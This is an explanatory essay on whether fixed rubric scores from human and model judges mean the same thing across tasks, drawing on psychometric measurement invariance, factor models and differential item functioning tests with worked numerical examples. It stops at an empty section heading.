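# Do fixed judging rubrics mean the same thing across different tasks?

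## What a rubric score is, and what it would take for it to mean the same thing

A rubric is a written guide for scoring work that has no single right answer. It names the qualities that count, describes weaker and stronger work on each, and usually attaches a number to each description. Teachers have long marked essays this way, and developers of language models now score their systems' output in much the same way. They then average or compare the scores across tasks that have little in common. This is sound only if a word such as "helpfulness" or "completeness", and each point on its scale, means the same thing in every task. Psychologists and educational testers have studied this condition for decades and have ways to check it.

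### From a response to a number

A rater reads a prompt, which is the request given to a model, and the model's response, then picks a point on a scale. The rater may be a person, such as a crowdworker or a specialist, or a *model judge*, a language model that receives the rubric, prompt and response and returns a score. Most rubrics have several *dimensions*, which are broad qualities such as coherence or safety, each with its own definition, scale and score. A *criterion* is a narrower requirement that a response either meets or fails, such as naming the maximum dose of a drug. A *fixed rubric* applies the same dimensions, definitions and scale points to every task, whereas a task-specific rubric covers one type of task or a single prompt.

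Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock offers its customers a fixed rubric for judging responses. AWS's documentation page *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5*, named after the judge model, gives the full instructions. For completeness, the judge decides whether a response contains "the necessary amount of information and details for answering the question". It chooses one of five labels, from "Not at all" to "Yes", and the software converts the label to a number from 0 to 4. The second-highest label, "Generally yes", is for a response that covers most of the core request but may lack some minor details. It scores 3, which is equivalent to 4 out of 5 on a scale that starts at 1.

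Separate scores often end up in a total. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe open-source software that computes it as follows:

total = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (sum of the positive weights)

Each v is the value a response earned on one item, between 0 and 1, and each w is that item's weight. Negative weights act as penalties, and the software raises totals below 0 to 0 and lowers totals above 1 to 1. A response with full marks for accuracy (weight 3), 0.75 for completeness (weight 2) and a penalty for rambling (weight −1) gets (3 + 1.5 − 1)/5 = 0.7. The formula treats 0.75 for completeness as the same amount of the same quality on every prompt.

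With a *holistic* rubric, the judge gives one overall score, so this arithmetic isn't needed. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on four models' answers to 200 prompts, with ten people and GPT-4 as raters. GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation with the people's of 0.680 when it scored separate skills and 0.641 when it gave one overall score, a small gain for scoring skills separately. The people and GPT-4 also erred differently. The people bunched their scores in the middle of the scale, and GPT-4, unlike the people, preferred the style of GPT-3.5 to that of Google's Bard on some skills.

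Scores given to single responses are then combined across tasks in leaderboards, release documents and training. Leaderboards rank models by average score, and Giskard's *Phare LLM Benchmark* (2025), a public safety ranking, averages each module over all its tasks and languages. Developers also cite scores when they release a model. In July 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on the company's automated behavioral audit, and a later Anthropic release document reported that Mythos 5.1 had slipped slightly on "overall misaligned behavior". In this audit, according to an unofficial summary, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a model judge scores roughly 30 dimensions in conversations that start from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. Scores are also used in training. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists improving models and producing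 data among the main uses of model judges. Some developers train on preference data, in which raters mark the better of two responses, and others use rubric scores directly as rewards. A leaderboard adds up scores from different tasks, a release document compares two models' averages over a mix of scenarios, and a training run pushes a single model towards whatever scored well anywhere in the mix.

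### Three reasons why averages differ between tasks

Suppose a rater using a fixed rubric gives "completeness, 4 out of 5" to a legal memo, a bug fix and a condolence letter. The memo covers the statute and the leading cases but skips a minor exception. The bug fix stops the crash but leaves one rare input unhandled. The letter names the woman who died, recalls something about her and offers help. It is harder to say why the letter lost a point, because a condolence letter has no list of required parts.

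The AWS instructions make some allowance for this by telling the judge to look for the requested facts in a factual question, missing critical steps in a procedural one, and a well-reasoned viewpoint in a question of opinion. Defenders of fixed rubrics can reasonably argue that a 4 then means "most of what this task needs" on every task, but the score depends heavily on what the rater thinks the task needs, and a condolence letter fits none of the three descriptions. The top score on FLASK's completeness scale calls for as much detail as possible and several examples, which might improve a memo but would be badly out of place in a condolence letter. Ye and colleagues limit this problem by having a model first pick the three most relevant of their twelve skills for each prompt, so a letter may not be scored on completeness at all.

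The same rater might then score several hundred responses of each type, giving the memos an average of 3.4, the bug fixes 4.0 and the letters 4.5.

The responses may really differ in quality, perhaps because the model leaves out more of what a memo needs than of what a letter needs. In that case the averages reflect a real difference, and the model's memo writing should be improved.

Or the rater may be stricter with memos. A lawyer who knows how much harm a missed exception can do takes off a full point for an omission, when an equally large one in a bug fix would go unpenalized. The score still measures coverage, but a memo needs better coverage to earn a 4. If someone could establish that this extra *severity* lowers memo scores by half a point, they could add the half point back.

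The word may instead refer to a different quality on each task. A rater who finds nothing missing from a letter still has to choose a number, and may base it on warmth. The 4.5 then measures warmth while the 3.4 measures coverage, so adding or subtracting points can't convert one into the other.

Of these explanations, only severity and a change of meaning are problems with the measurement. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental traits, call the absence of both *measurement invariance*, which means that responses of equal true quality have the same distribution of scores regardless of task. The averages alone cannot show whether it holds, because any of the explanations could produce them.

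A rubric's own rules can change what a score means, even when the rater follows them correctly. In the AWS dimension for logical coherence, a response that presents facts without drawing conclusions automatically gets the top score because it has no gaps in its reasoning. A top score can therefore mean either that the argument in a memo held together or that a reply to a request for a phone number contained no argument. The average will rise with the share of simple lookups in the test set, even if the model reasons no better. AWS handles instruction-following more carefully. If a prompt contains no explicit instructions, the judge answers "Not applicable" and the software produces no score.

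A rater's severity on one task affects some comparisons and not others. If two models answer the same prompts and the rater takes half a point off every memo from both, the gap between the models doesn't change. The half point matters when someone compares the memo average with the letter average, or when one model's test set has more memos than the other's. A change in what the score means is a problem even when both models answer the same prompts. If one model writes warmer letters and the other writes more thorough memos, a reader learns little about either quality from an average over both tasks.

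### Construct, reliability and validity

Completeness is a *construct*, a quality that raters want to measure but cannot observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this idea from the social sciences to computing. Following earlier political scientists, they framed *reliability* as the question "can it be repeated?" and *validity* as "is it right?". In one of their examples, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. We can see that such a score is unreliable without having a theory of good teaching.

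Errors that repeat are harder to see. If each reading of a person's height is the true height plus a random error that averages zero, the mean of many readings approaches the truth. Jacobs and Wallach point out that self-reported heights on dating sites break that condition, because men exaggerate more often than women and by more. Collecting more profiles does not correct this bias, and collecting more scores does not correct for a rater's leniency. A score can be written as x = q + b + ε, where q is the quality of the response, b is the rater's leniency on that type of task and ε is random error. Averaging over thousands of memos removes ε but leaves b unchanged.

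Their account of American health care comes closer to a change of meaning. Some health systems chose patients for extra help using models that treated the cost of care as a proxy for need. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs because their access to care differed, and only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. Even when costs were recorded accurately, they were a poor measure of need, and the same dollar figure meant a different level of need in each group.

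Poor validity and poor reliability call for different repairs. According to *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), a test with poor validity may still measure something else, while a test with poor reliability may rest on a sound idea of the construct and need only better execution. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats two standard checks as central to validity: different measures of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different constructs should diverge (discriminant validity).

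Close agreement among raters is weaker than either. Two people who both judge completeness by counting paragraphs will rarely disagree, but both will give low scores to some of the best condolence letters because they are short.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) reports an experiment in which teams of three AI agents planned a trip while one agent worked from a false destination. A model judge counted "hallucinations" by flagging every statement that contradicted the true facts. When the agents could read each other's messages, the rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554, and Rodrigues at first thought the error was spreading through the team. But a planner that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has caught the error, and the judge's instructions would flag that sentence too. Three judges from different vendors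 then relabeled the outputs. When every mention of a wrong value counted, their labels agreed well with the original judge's and showed a rise of 0.200. When only values that an agent asserted as its own counted, the change was −0.021, which is indistinguishable from zero. No human has checked these labels yet, and some later runs showed a small rise in asserted errors. Still, most of the original rise seems to have come from the instruction to flag every contradiction, and adding more judges with the same instruction would only have confirmed that rise.

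Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven model judges to decide whether a claim goes further than its evidence, then made small edits to the text. Some edits altered only format, word order or register and should have left the verdict unchanged. Others, such as deleting a "may", should have changed it, and three human annotators confirmed the direction. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. A judge that always returned the same verdict would score 100% for stability, so stability alone doesn't show that a judge is good. These figures are for overclaiming only, and could be better or worse for completeness. Chen and colleagues also found that a program using only surface form could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers,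 so even agreement with people can rest partly on things like length and layout.

### The measurement view of AI evaluation

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem, and they separate four levels. The *background concept* covers everything people mean by a word. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition that ties the word to things a rater can observe. *Instruments*, such as guidelines, judges and scoring rules, apply the definition, and *measurements* are the resulting numbers. In the running example, the AWS prompt is part of the instrument and the 4 is a measurement.

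Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept to the instrument without an explicit definition, which leaves raters to rely on their own understanding. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two well-known tests of stereotyping, whose crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype. A fixed rubric can create the same problem in each new task. AWS's overview page, *model evaluation metrics*, describes completeness in one line as how well a response answers every question in the prompt, but a request for a condolence letter may contain no question.

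On this view, a score is valid or invalid for a particular use. An instrument that works in one context may fail in another, so Wallach and colleagues want researchers to re-examine it whenever they use it in a new one. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) is stricter and ties validity to a particular outcome, pair of prompts, target population and sampling plan. Wallach and colleagues argue that systems are now used in so many real settings that it is no longer enough for current evaluations to more or less work and be widely used. Their argument is about method and doesn't establish whether any given rubric fails in a new context.

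In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmark papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions dealt with contested concepts such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. The reviewers' own ratings were shaky, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.524 on a sample of 46 papers reviewed twice. Model judges appeared in 17.1% of the benchmarks and human ratings in 13.0%, so the review describes benchmarks in general more than rubric scoring, but many rubrics also use contested terms like harmlessness.

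Chehbouni and colleagues conclude that model judges have been adopted faster than the evidence justifies. Their position paper draws on commonly cited work and is not meant to be exhaustive. They find that researchers have tested reliability at length, for instance by swapping the order of two answers to see whether the verdict flips, but have tested validity far less. The usual evidence for validity is a correlation with human scores, which is a form of convergent validity. This evidence is only as good as the human scores, which researchers have often collected with vague instructions and shifting definitions.

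Their best example is SummEval, a collection of human-rated news summaries that many studies use to validate judges. The original raters scored fluency, meaning the grammar and writing of individual sentences, from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Chehbouni and colleagues looked up how three later papers asked a model judge to rate what they also called fluency. One used its own definition and a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition but labeled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder, and used scales up to 5 and up to 100. The third gave no definition and asked either for a score from 1 to 10 or for the more fluent of two summaries. These differences arose within a single task, on a quality people might expect to agree about, so a judge's correlation with human ratings on SummEval is very weak evidence of what its 4 for completeness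 means on a legal memo.

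## How measurement invariance is defined and tested

Psychometricians developed measurement invariance for tests that people take, out of concern that a test may work differently for men and women, or for applicants from different backgrounds. Rubric scores measure responses instead of people, and a response's group is the task it answers. The definition applies unchanged, as do most of the methods and most of the arguments about them.

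### The definition

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave the standard definition, crediting it to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh. Let X be the score, ξ (the Greek letter xi) the true quality of the response, and g the task. Invariance holds if, for every level of quality and every task,

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

F stands for the distribution of scores and the bar means "given". Under invariance, if you know how good a response is, knowing its task does not help predict its score. If memos at some level of coverage get a 4 half the time and a 3 the other half, bug fixes and letters at that level must do the same.

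Scores can be invariant without being valid. A judge that picked scores at random would satisfy the equation, because its scores would depend on neither quality nor task. The result also depends on how the researcher defines the groups. Meredith pointed out that a test can be invariant between men and women but fail when a researcher divides each sex by age. Similarly, a rubric could be invariant between memos and letters but not between short and long memos.

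In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) apply Meredith's definition with people and language models as the groups. They argue that a personality test made for people may measure something else in a model, or nothing. One of their examples shows why equal averages are not evidence of invariance. On a personality test with a scale from 1 to 5, human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. Because the test scores some items in reverse, a model that gives the same answer to every item can average in that range even though its answers have nothing to do with personality.

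### The factor model and its four levels

Nobody can observe ξ, so researchers assume a model of how quality produces scores and test that. The usual one is the factor model:

x = τ_g + λ_g ξ + ε

The *intercept* τ is the expected score at the reference level of quality, ξ = 0. The *loading* λ is how many points the score rises when quality rises by one unit, and ε is random error. The subscript g marks the task, so each task can have its own intercept and loading. If a rater is stricter with memos, the intercept for memos is lower. If a rater pays less attention to coverage in letters, the loading for letters is lower.

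Researchers usually test invariance in four stages. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) defines each stage by which parts of the model are equal across groups. Each stage keeps the equalities of the previous one.

| Level | What is equal across tasks | Comparison it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which scores reflect which quality | The list of dimensions, but no numbers |
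| Metric | Loadings | Gains in quality, and how widely quality varies |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average quality |
| Strict | Error variances | How often equally good responses pass a cutoff |

Suppose completeness has a loading of 0.8 on both letters and memos, but an intercept of 3.0 on letters and 2.4 on memos. A letter and a memo of equal quality, ξ = 1, have expected scores of 3.0 + 0.8 = 3.8 and 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2. This is metric invariance without scalar invariance. The memo's expected score is 0.6 points lower at every level of quality, but a one-unit improvement adds 0.8 points on either task. A developer could therefore tell whether a new version of a model had improved more on memos or on letters, but not which of the two it now does better.

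Different loadings cause a larger problem. If both intercepts are 3.0 but the loading is 0.8 on memos and 0.3 on letters, perhaps because the rater scores letters mostly on warmth, the same one-unit gain in coverage adds 0.8 points to a memo and 0.3 to a letter. The developer would wrongly conclude that the memos had improved more. No fixed correction can solve this, because the gap between the two scores changes direction. At ξ = 1 the memo scores 3.8 and the letter 3.3, while at ξ = −1 the memo scores 2.2 and the letter 2.7.

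Configural invariance fails when scores group together differently across tasks. If scores for "covers every point" and "includes the relevant details" rise and fall together on memos but are unrelated on letters, they don't measure a single quality of completeness that can be compared between the two.

Correlations are the usual evidence for model judges, but they cannot reveal a difference in intercepts, because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of model judges marking student essays, gives an example in which the groups are judges instead of tasks. The largest effect in the study was the difference in how harshly the judges scored, yet their correlations were similar, all falling between .47 and .56 across more than 100,000 scoring events.

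Rankings can survive a shift in intercepts for the same reason. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty language models a series of choices between two defensible actions to measure their cultural values. The models kept broadly the same order across topics, assigned roles and languages, even where their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. Unequal intercepts would produce this pattern, although the test measures values rather than the quality of responses.

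### Equal error, and single scores

Many researchers stop at scalar invariance, since it is enough for comparing averages when scores are continuous. Meredith thought fairness required more. If an employer hires everyone above a cutoff and the test is noisier for one group, equally qualified people will have different chances of getting the job.

The same thing happens when a developer keeps only high-scoring responses as training data. Suppose a memo and a letter both have an expected score of 3.8 and the cutoff is 4.5. If random error has a standard deviation of 0.35 on memos and 0.7 on letters, about 2% of such memos will pass, compared with about 16% of equally good letters. Far more letters than memos will pass despite an expected score below the cutoff, even though the two tasks have identical loadings and intercepts.

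Even under strict invariance, a memo and a letter that both score 4 are not necessarily equal in quality. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, observes that invariance is usually defined by the score expected for a person at a given true level, whereas a practitioner has the score and wants to know the level. Because scores contain error, the best estimate of true quality lies between the score and the group's average, so the same score leads to different estimates in groups with different averages. When reliability ω (the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality) is the same in both groups, the estimates differ by κ(1 − ω), where κ is the difference between the groups' average quality. If letters are on average half a standard deviation better than memos and ω is 0.8, a letter with the same score as a memo is probably better by 0.1 standard deviations, or by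 0.25 if ω is 0.5.

Sočan found such an effect in a questionnaire on psychological resilience scored from 0 to 40. The scores met the standard for scalar invariance, but people with more education were more resilient on average and their scores were slightly less reliable. If two people had the same total below 32.8, the better-educated one was probably more resilient. This effect matters little for a leaderboard, which averages many scores, but it matters more when someone uses single scores from different tasks, for example to decide which responses a person should check.

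### Running the test

The test needs several scores for the same quality. AWS's judge returns one number per response for completeness, which isn't enough to separate loading, intercept and error. A judge would have to answer several sub-questions about each response, such as whether it covers the main request, the details, the exceptions and the next steps. With such scores for several hundred memos and several hundred letters, an analyst can fit a series of *nested* models, each adding equality constraints to the one before.

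The configural model gives each task its own loadings, intercepts and error variances. Each task supplies 14 observed quantities (four averages, four variances and six covariances), and the model fits them with 12 parameters, so the two tasks together leave 4 *degrees of freedom*, or ways the data could contradict the model. Making the four loadings equal across tasks removes four parameters and adds one for the difference in the spread of quality, which raises the degrees of freedom to 7. Making the intercepts equal removes four more and adds one for the difference in average quality, which raises the degrees of freedom to 10. Making the error variances equal removes another four and adds none, which raises them to 14.

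Each constraint makes the fit somewhat worse. The chi-square statistic measures misfit, and if the constraints are true, it should rise by roughly the number of degrees of freedom gained. Meredith's example used twelve cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. One model let some tests have their own sex differences in average score, beyond what the underlying abilities could explain, and had a chi-square of 143.27 on 129 degrees of freedom. Removing those differences from the model raised chi-square to 191.05 on 137 degrees of freedom. It rose by nearly 48, when chance would produce a rise of about 8, which is strong evidence that the intercepts differed. One of the tests was general information, and Meredith thought the men did better on it because they had more schooling.

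A model judge can produce thousands of scores in an afternoon, and with very large samples the chi-square test flags differences too small to matter. Analysts therefore also look at two fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a factor model fits than one in which nothing is correlated, and its best value is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, and its best value is 0. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, reports the usual cutoffs from 2007, under which added constraints should not change the CFI by more than .01 or the RMSEA by more than .015. These cutoffs are conventions, and meeting them does not confirm a model because, as Bratt notes, factor analysis can only fail to disconfirm one.

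A rater using a scale from 1 to 5 cannot give a 3.8, so analysts add *thresholds* to the model. They assume that the rater forms a continuous impression, which follows the factor model, and that four thresholds divide it into five scores. An impression between the third and fourth thresholds becomes a 4. Raters can differ on a single threshold. For example, a lawyer might give a memo a 4 as readily as anyone else but almost never give a 5, which would lower the scores of only the best memos. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) treats equal thresholds as the usual minimum for comparing the average scores of people and language models. Lin adds that comparisons between models, model versions or sets of prompts may need the same evidence.

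Pass-or-fail criteria are even harder to compare across tasks. Tse and colleagues show that scalar invariance is enough to compare average underlying quality when items have more than two ordered categories, but not when they are yes-or-no. Comparing average raw scores requires strict invariance for both kinds of item. As with the training-data cutoff, the problem arises because a yes-or-no criterion applies a cutoff to every response. Many rubrics consist entirely of such criteria, and a task's pass rate can differ just because the judge is more erratic on that task.

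### Partial and approximate invariance

Psychologists usually achieve only *partial* invariance, in which most parameters are equal and a few are not (Lai, 2021). Suppose three of the four sub-questions have equal parameters on memos and letters, but the one about exceptions has a much lower intercept on letters because letters seldom have exceptions to cover. An analyst can give that sub-question its own intercept on letters and compare average quality using the other three.

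To find the items that are not invariant, analysts often use modification indices, which estimate how much dropping a given constraint would improve the model's fit. In *Measurement Invariance*, Cheung (2025) lists this method along with alternatives such as comparing items directly. The search can flag the wrong items, which Lai warns can add bias.

*Approximate Measurement Invariance* explains that partial invariance sets small differences to zero and leaves large ones free. *Approximate* invariance lets every parameter vary a little. In alignment, the most common version, a program starts from the configural model and, for each parameter, looks for the largest set of groups in which its value is about the same. Bratt reports that alignment's inventors first suggested that group comparisons are usually safe if up to 20% of the parameters differ, and later accepted higher shares. Four sub-questions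 on ten tasks have 80 loadings and intercepts in total, so a 20% limit would allow 16 of them to differ.

These methods make comparisons possible, but they also change what is compared. If the program sets aside one sub-question for letters and another for bug fixes, the gap between memos and letters is based on different sub-questions from the gap between memos and bug fixes. The analysis also doesn't explain why a sub-question behaves differently. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) suggests this lack of explanation may be one reason researchers seldom test invariance.

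### Severity or quality: the identification problem

Making four intercepts equal adds only three degrees of freedom, because the analyst uses one to estimate the difference in average quality. With a single score per response, that estimate would use the only degree of freedom, leaving none to test whether the intercepts are equal.

Suppose letters average 3.8 and memos 3.2, with a loading of 0.8 on both. The responses may be equally good, with an average quality of 1 on both tasks and intercepts of 3.0 for letters and 2.4 for memos. Or the intercept may be 3.0 on both tasks, with an average quality of 1 for letters but only 0.25 for memos. Both accounts predict the same scores. Scoring a memo as a letter would distinguish them, but each response belongs to only one task. This is an *identification problem*. Several sets of parameters fit the data equally well, and more data of the same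 kind will not help.

Adding sub-questions solves only part of the problem. If the rater takes 0.6 points off memos on one sub-question out of four, the test can detect it. If the rater takes 0.6 off all four and their loadings are equal, the whole deduction will appear in the model as lower quality, and the scores will pass the test for scalar invariance. The test of loadings has the same weakness. If the rater responds half as strongly to quality on every sub-question when scoring letters, the scores will be the same as if the letters varied half as much in quality. Meredith saw a related difficulty in his own framework, which could not distinguish some kinds of bias from natural differences between groups.

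A failed invariance test shows that at least one sub-question works differently across tasks. A pass is much weaker evidence, because it rules out uneven severity but not uniform severity, where a judge is stricter on every sub-question for one task than for another. This gap matters a lot for rubric scores, because a judge that is strict with legal work is likely to be strict about all of it. To detect uniform severity, researchers need something that links the tasks, such as responses whose relative quality they know from another source.

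### Is invariance necessary?

Sühr and colleagues call measurement invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations, which is the majority view in the psychometric literature. The main challenge comes from researchers who compare values across countries, a field where full invariance almost never holds.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, argue that invariance tests often fail because of arithmetic, not because people understand the questions differently. On a closed scale, a group whose average is close to one end has little room to vary. If scores from 1 to 5 average 3, their standard deviation can be as high as 2, but if they average 4.9, it cannot exceed about 0.6. Items that barely vary cannot have large loadings. If a model writes excellent condolence letters, completeness could therefore have a low loading on letters even if raters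 understand it exactly as they do on memos.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) that factor models for ordered categories already handle scores that cluster near an endpoint. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert restated their case in *Against the Mainstream* (2023) and gave a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. Both sides are partly right about rubrics. An analyst should model the thresholds between scores before concluding that a word has changed its meaning, but if 95% of letters get a 5, the remaining 5% provide little information for any model.

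The two sides also disagree about what would show that scores are comparable. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, a reply hosted by Rudnev (2016), Welzel proposed judging measures by their consequences. Two people can reach the same total through different answers, and Welzel regards those combinations of answers as interchangeable if the totals lead to the same outcomes. A developer could apply this by checking whether a score of 4 goes with the same share of satisfied users on every task. Meuleman and colleagues object that such a check assumes what it is meant to establish, because the outcome must itself be comparable. This objection is particularly strong for rubrics because users may accept responses for different reasons on different tasks. A programmer who accepts a bug fix has usually run it, while someone who accepts a condolence letter may just be too tired to ask for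 a better one.

Part of the disagreement is about how a total relates to the scores it adds up. In a *reflective* model, an underlying quality causes the separate scores, so they should be correlated. In a *formative* model, the scores make up the quality and need not be correlated. Bratt's example is alcohol consumption, which a survey can add up across types of drink even if people who drink a lot of beer drink little wine. Welzel and colleagues regard values as formative. Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel's group has not given enough theoretical reasons for this.

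A weighted rubric total is formative almost by design. Accurate responses don't have to be concise, so a low correlation between accuracy and concision is no reason to distrust the total. But whoever sets the weights still has to justify them. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a popular test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average gives law almost six times the weight, though nothing about general intelligence calls for that. The parts must also be comparable. A survey can add up glasses of beer and wine, but its totals can't be compared between two countries if a glass is twice as large in one as in the other. So even when the total is treated as formative, the question of invariance still applies to each dimension.

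Welzel and colleagues also argue that averaging by country solves the problem because most errors are random and cancel out. Bratt tested a version of this argument on trust in other people and in political institutions, using 546,954 survey respondents in 39 European countries. Simple country averages were practically indistinguishable from scores that allowed for approximate invariance, although the confidence intervals for the simple averages could be too narrow. This is good evidence that elaborate adjustments may change little, but it doesn't rule out uniform severity, which would lower both kinds of score alike. Bratt also found that measurement invariance does not guarantee that measures are equivalent.

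Robitzsch and Lüdtke, whom Bratt counts among the strong critics, reject the invariance requirement on other grounds. They accept that invariance tests help researchers understand their data, but they write, in a passage Bratt quotes, that the tests "should not replace the difficult non-statistical task of demonstrating measurement equivalence". In their view, when invariance fails, the difference between groups can be defined in several defensible ways, none of which is uniquely correct.

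Suppose memos score lower than letters by 0.2 points on covering the main request, 0.2 on details and 1.1 on exceptions. The average gap is 0.5, but a method based on partial invariance would probably treat the third figure as an outlier and estimate the gap at 0.2. If covering exceptions is part of what makes a memo complete, 0.5 describes the model's memos better, because the adjustment removes a real weakness. The 0.2 estimate is better if the judge marks memos down for exceptions that no client would care about. Choosing between the two requires a judgment about what makes a memo complete, which can't be made from fit indices.

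## How to find a criterion or rater that behaves differently for some content

A factor model can show that completeness scores work differently on memos and letters, but to repair the rubric, a developer needs to know which criterion or judge is responsible. Educational testers have a simpler method for this, which suits pass/fail criteria. The analyst takes responses that are about equally good overall and compares their pass rates on one criterion between two kinds of content. If the rates still differ, the criterion shows *differential item functioning* (DIF). Testers use the method to find, for example, questions that become harder in translation. A related analysis looks for raters who are stricter with some kinds of content than others.

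### Comparing like with like

Suppose a rubric for a general-purpose assistant includes the criterion "cites sources", and health answers meet it more often than travel answers. The health answers may be better overall, in which case they would do better on most criteria. Testers call this raw gap *impact*. Dorans and Holland (1992) distinguished impact from differential item functioning (DIF) in *DIF Detection and Description* and pointed out the need to "compare the comparable".

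Matching on overall quality can shrink or widen a gap between groups. Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning* analyzes a 31-question mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On the last question, 32.1% of male students and 25.3% of female students answered correctly, but the gap was negligible among students with similar total scores. On question 12, female students were ahead by only 3.1 percentage points. Male students had slightly higher totals on average, so matching widened that gap, and it counted as moderate DIF.

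### A worked Mantel-Haenszel test

Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, described how to test for DIF with a statistic that combines several two-by-two tables. The analyst first sorts the responses into *strata* with similar totals on the rubric. Say that one stratum holds 100 answers, each of which met seven of ten criteria:

| | Meets "cites sources" | Fails it |
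|---|---|---|
| Health answers | 40 | 10 |
| Travel answers | 25 | 25 |

The odds that a health answer meets the criterion are 40 to 10, or 4. The odds for a travel answer are 25 to 25, or 1. The odds ratio is therefore 4, whereas a criterion without DIF would have a ratio of 1.

Odds ratios of 4 and ¼ describe equally large gaps in opposite directions, which is easy to overlook. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test developer, therefore converts them to a symmetrical scale called delta:

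Δ = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio)

In the example, Δ = −2.35 × 1.386 = −3.26. Health is the *reference group* and travel is the *focal group*, the one the criterion may put at a disadvantage. A negative delta means the criterion is harder for the focal group.

ETS treats a delta below 1 in either direction as negligible, from 1 to 1.5 as moderate and above 1.5 as large. According to *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!*, delta must also exceed 1 by roughly two standard errors to count as large. With only 100 answers, the standard error is 1.06, so delta must exceed about 3.1. The delta in the example is more than twice the 1.5 threshold but only just meets this second requirement.

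Now add a second stratum of weaker answers, in which 20 of 50 health answers and 10 of 50 travel answers cite sources. Its odds ratio is 2.67. The Mantel-Haenszel estimate combines the strata:

odds ratio = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

A and B are the numbers of reference-group answers that meet and fail the criterion, C and D are the corresponding numbers for the focal group, and N is the size of the stratum. Combining the two strata gives (10 + 8) / (2.5 + 3) = 3.27, or a delta of −2.79.

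To test the gap, the analyst first calculates how many passes health answers would have if content made no difference. They would have half of the 65 passes in the first stratum and half of the 30 in the second, or 47.5 in all. They actually have 60. The Mantel-Haenszel chi-square compares this excess with the variation expected by chance. Here it is 13.0, and it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time by chance alone.

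Large samples make even trivial gaps statistically significant, as they do in tests of factor models, so the size categories matter. In Briggs's data, eight of the 31 questions had significant gaps, but only three of those were moderate and none was large.

A dimension scored from 1 to 5 needs a slightly different test. *Evaluation of the Magnitude of Differential Item Functioning in Polytomous Items* (Thayer and Zwick, 1994) discusses Nathan Mantel's extension for ordered scores, which compares the groups' average scores within each stratum instead of their pass rates.

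### Gaps that change with quality

In the example, health answers were more likely to cite sources in both strata. DIF is *uniform* when one group has the same advantage at every level of quality. It is *non-uniform* when the advantage changes with quality, sometimes switching from one group to the other. The Mantel-Haenszel test is poor at finding non-uniform DIF because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out.

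Logistic regression can detect both kinds. For each criterion, the analyst fits

log odds of meeting the criterion = b₀ + b₁s + b₂g + b₃sg

where s is the response's total and g is 0 for health answers and 1 for travel answers. The analyst starts with b₀ and b₁ only, then adds b₂ and finally b₃. If adding b₂ clearly improves the fit, the criterion is harder for one kind of content. If adding b₃ improves it further, the criterion also responds more strongly to quality for one kind of content than for the other. In the language of factor models, b₂ is a difference in intercepts and b₃ a difference in loadings.

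Briggs illustrates non-uniform DIF with two groups whose slopes are 1.5 and 0.6. At one unit above average quality, 82% of the first group pass and 65% of the second. At one unit below average, 18% of the first group pass and 35% of the second. "Cites sources" could behave this way if good health answers nearly always cite something and poor ones rarely do, while citing has little to do with quality in travel answers. An analyst who looked only at the average gap between the two groups might conclude that the criterion worked the same way for both.

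For the question with the largest DIF on the mathematics test, adding a term for sex reduced the misfit by 18.5, far above the usual cutoff of 3.84. Also letting the slope differ by sex reduced it by only another 0.002. The DIF was therefore uniform, meaning that female students were at the same disadvantage whatever their total score.

### When the matching total is biased

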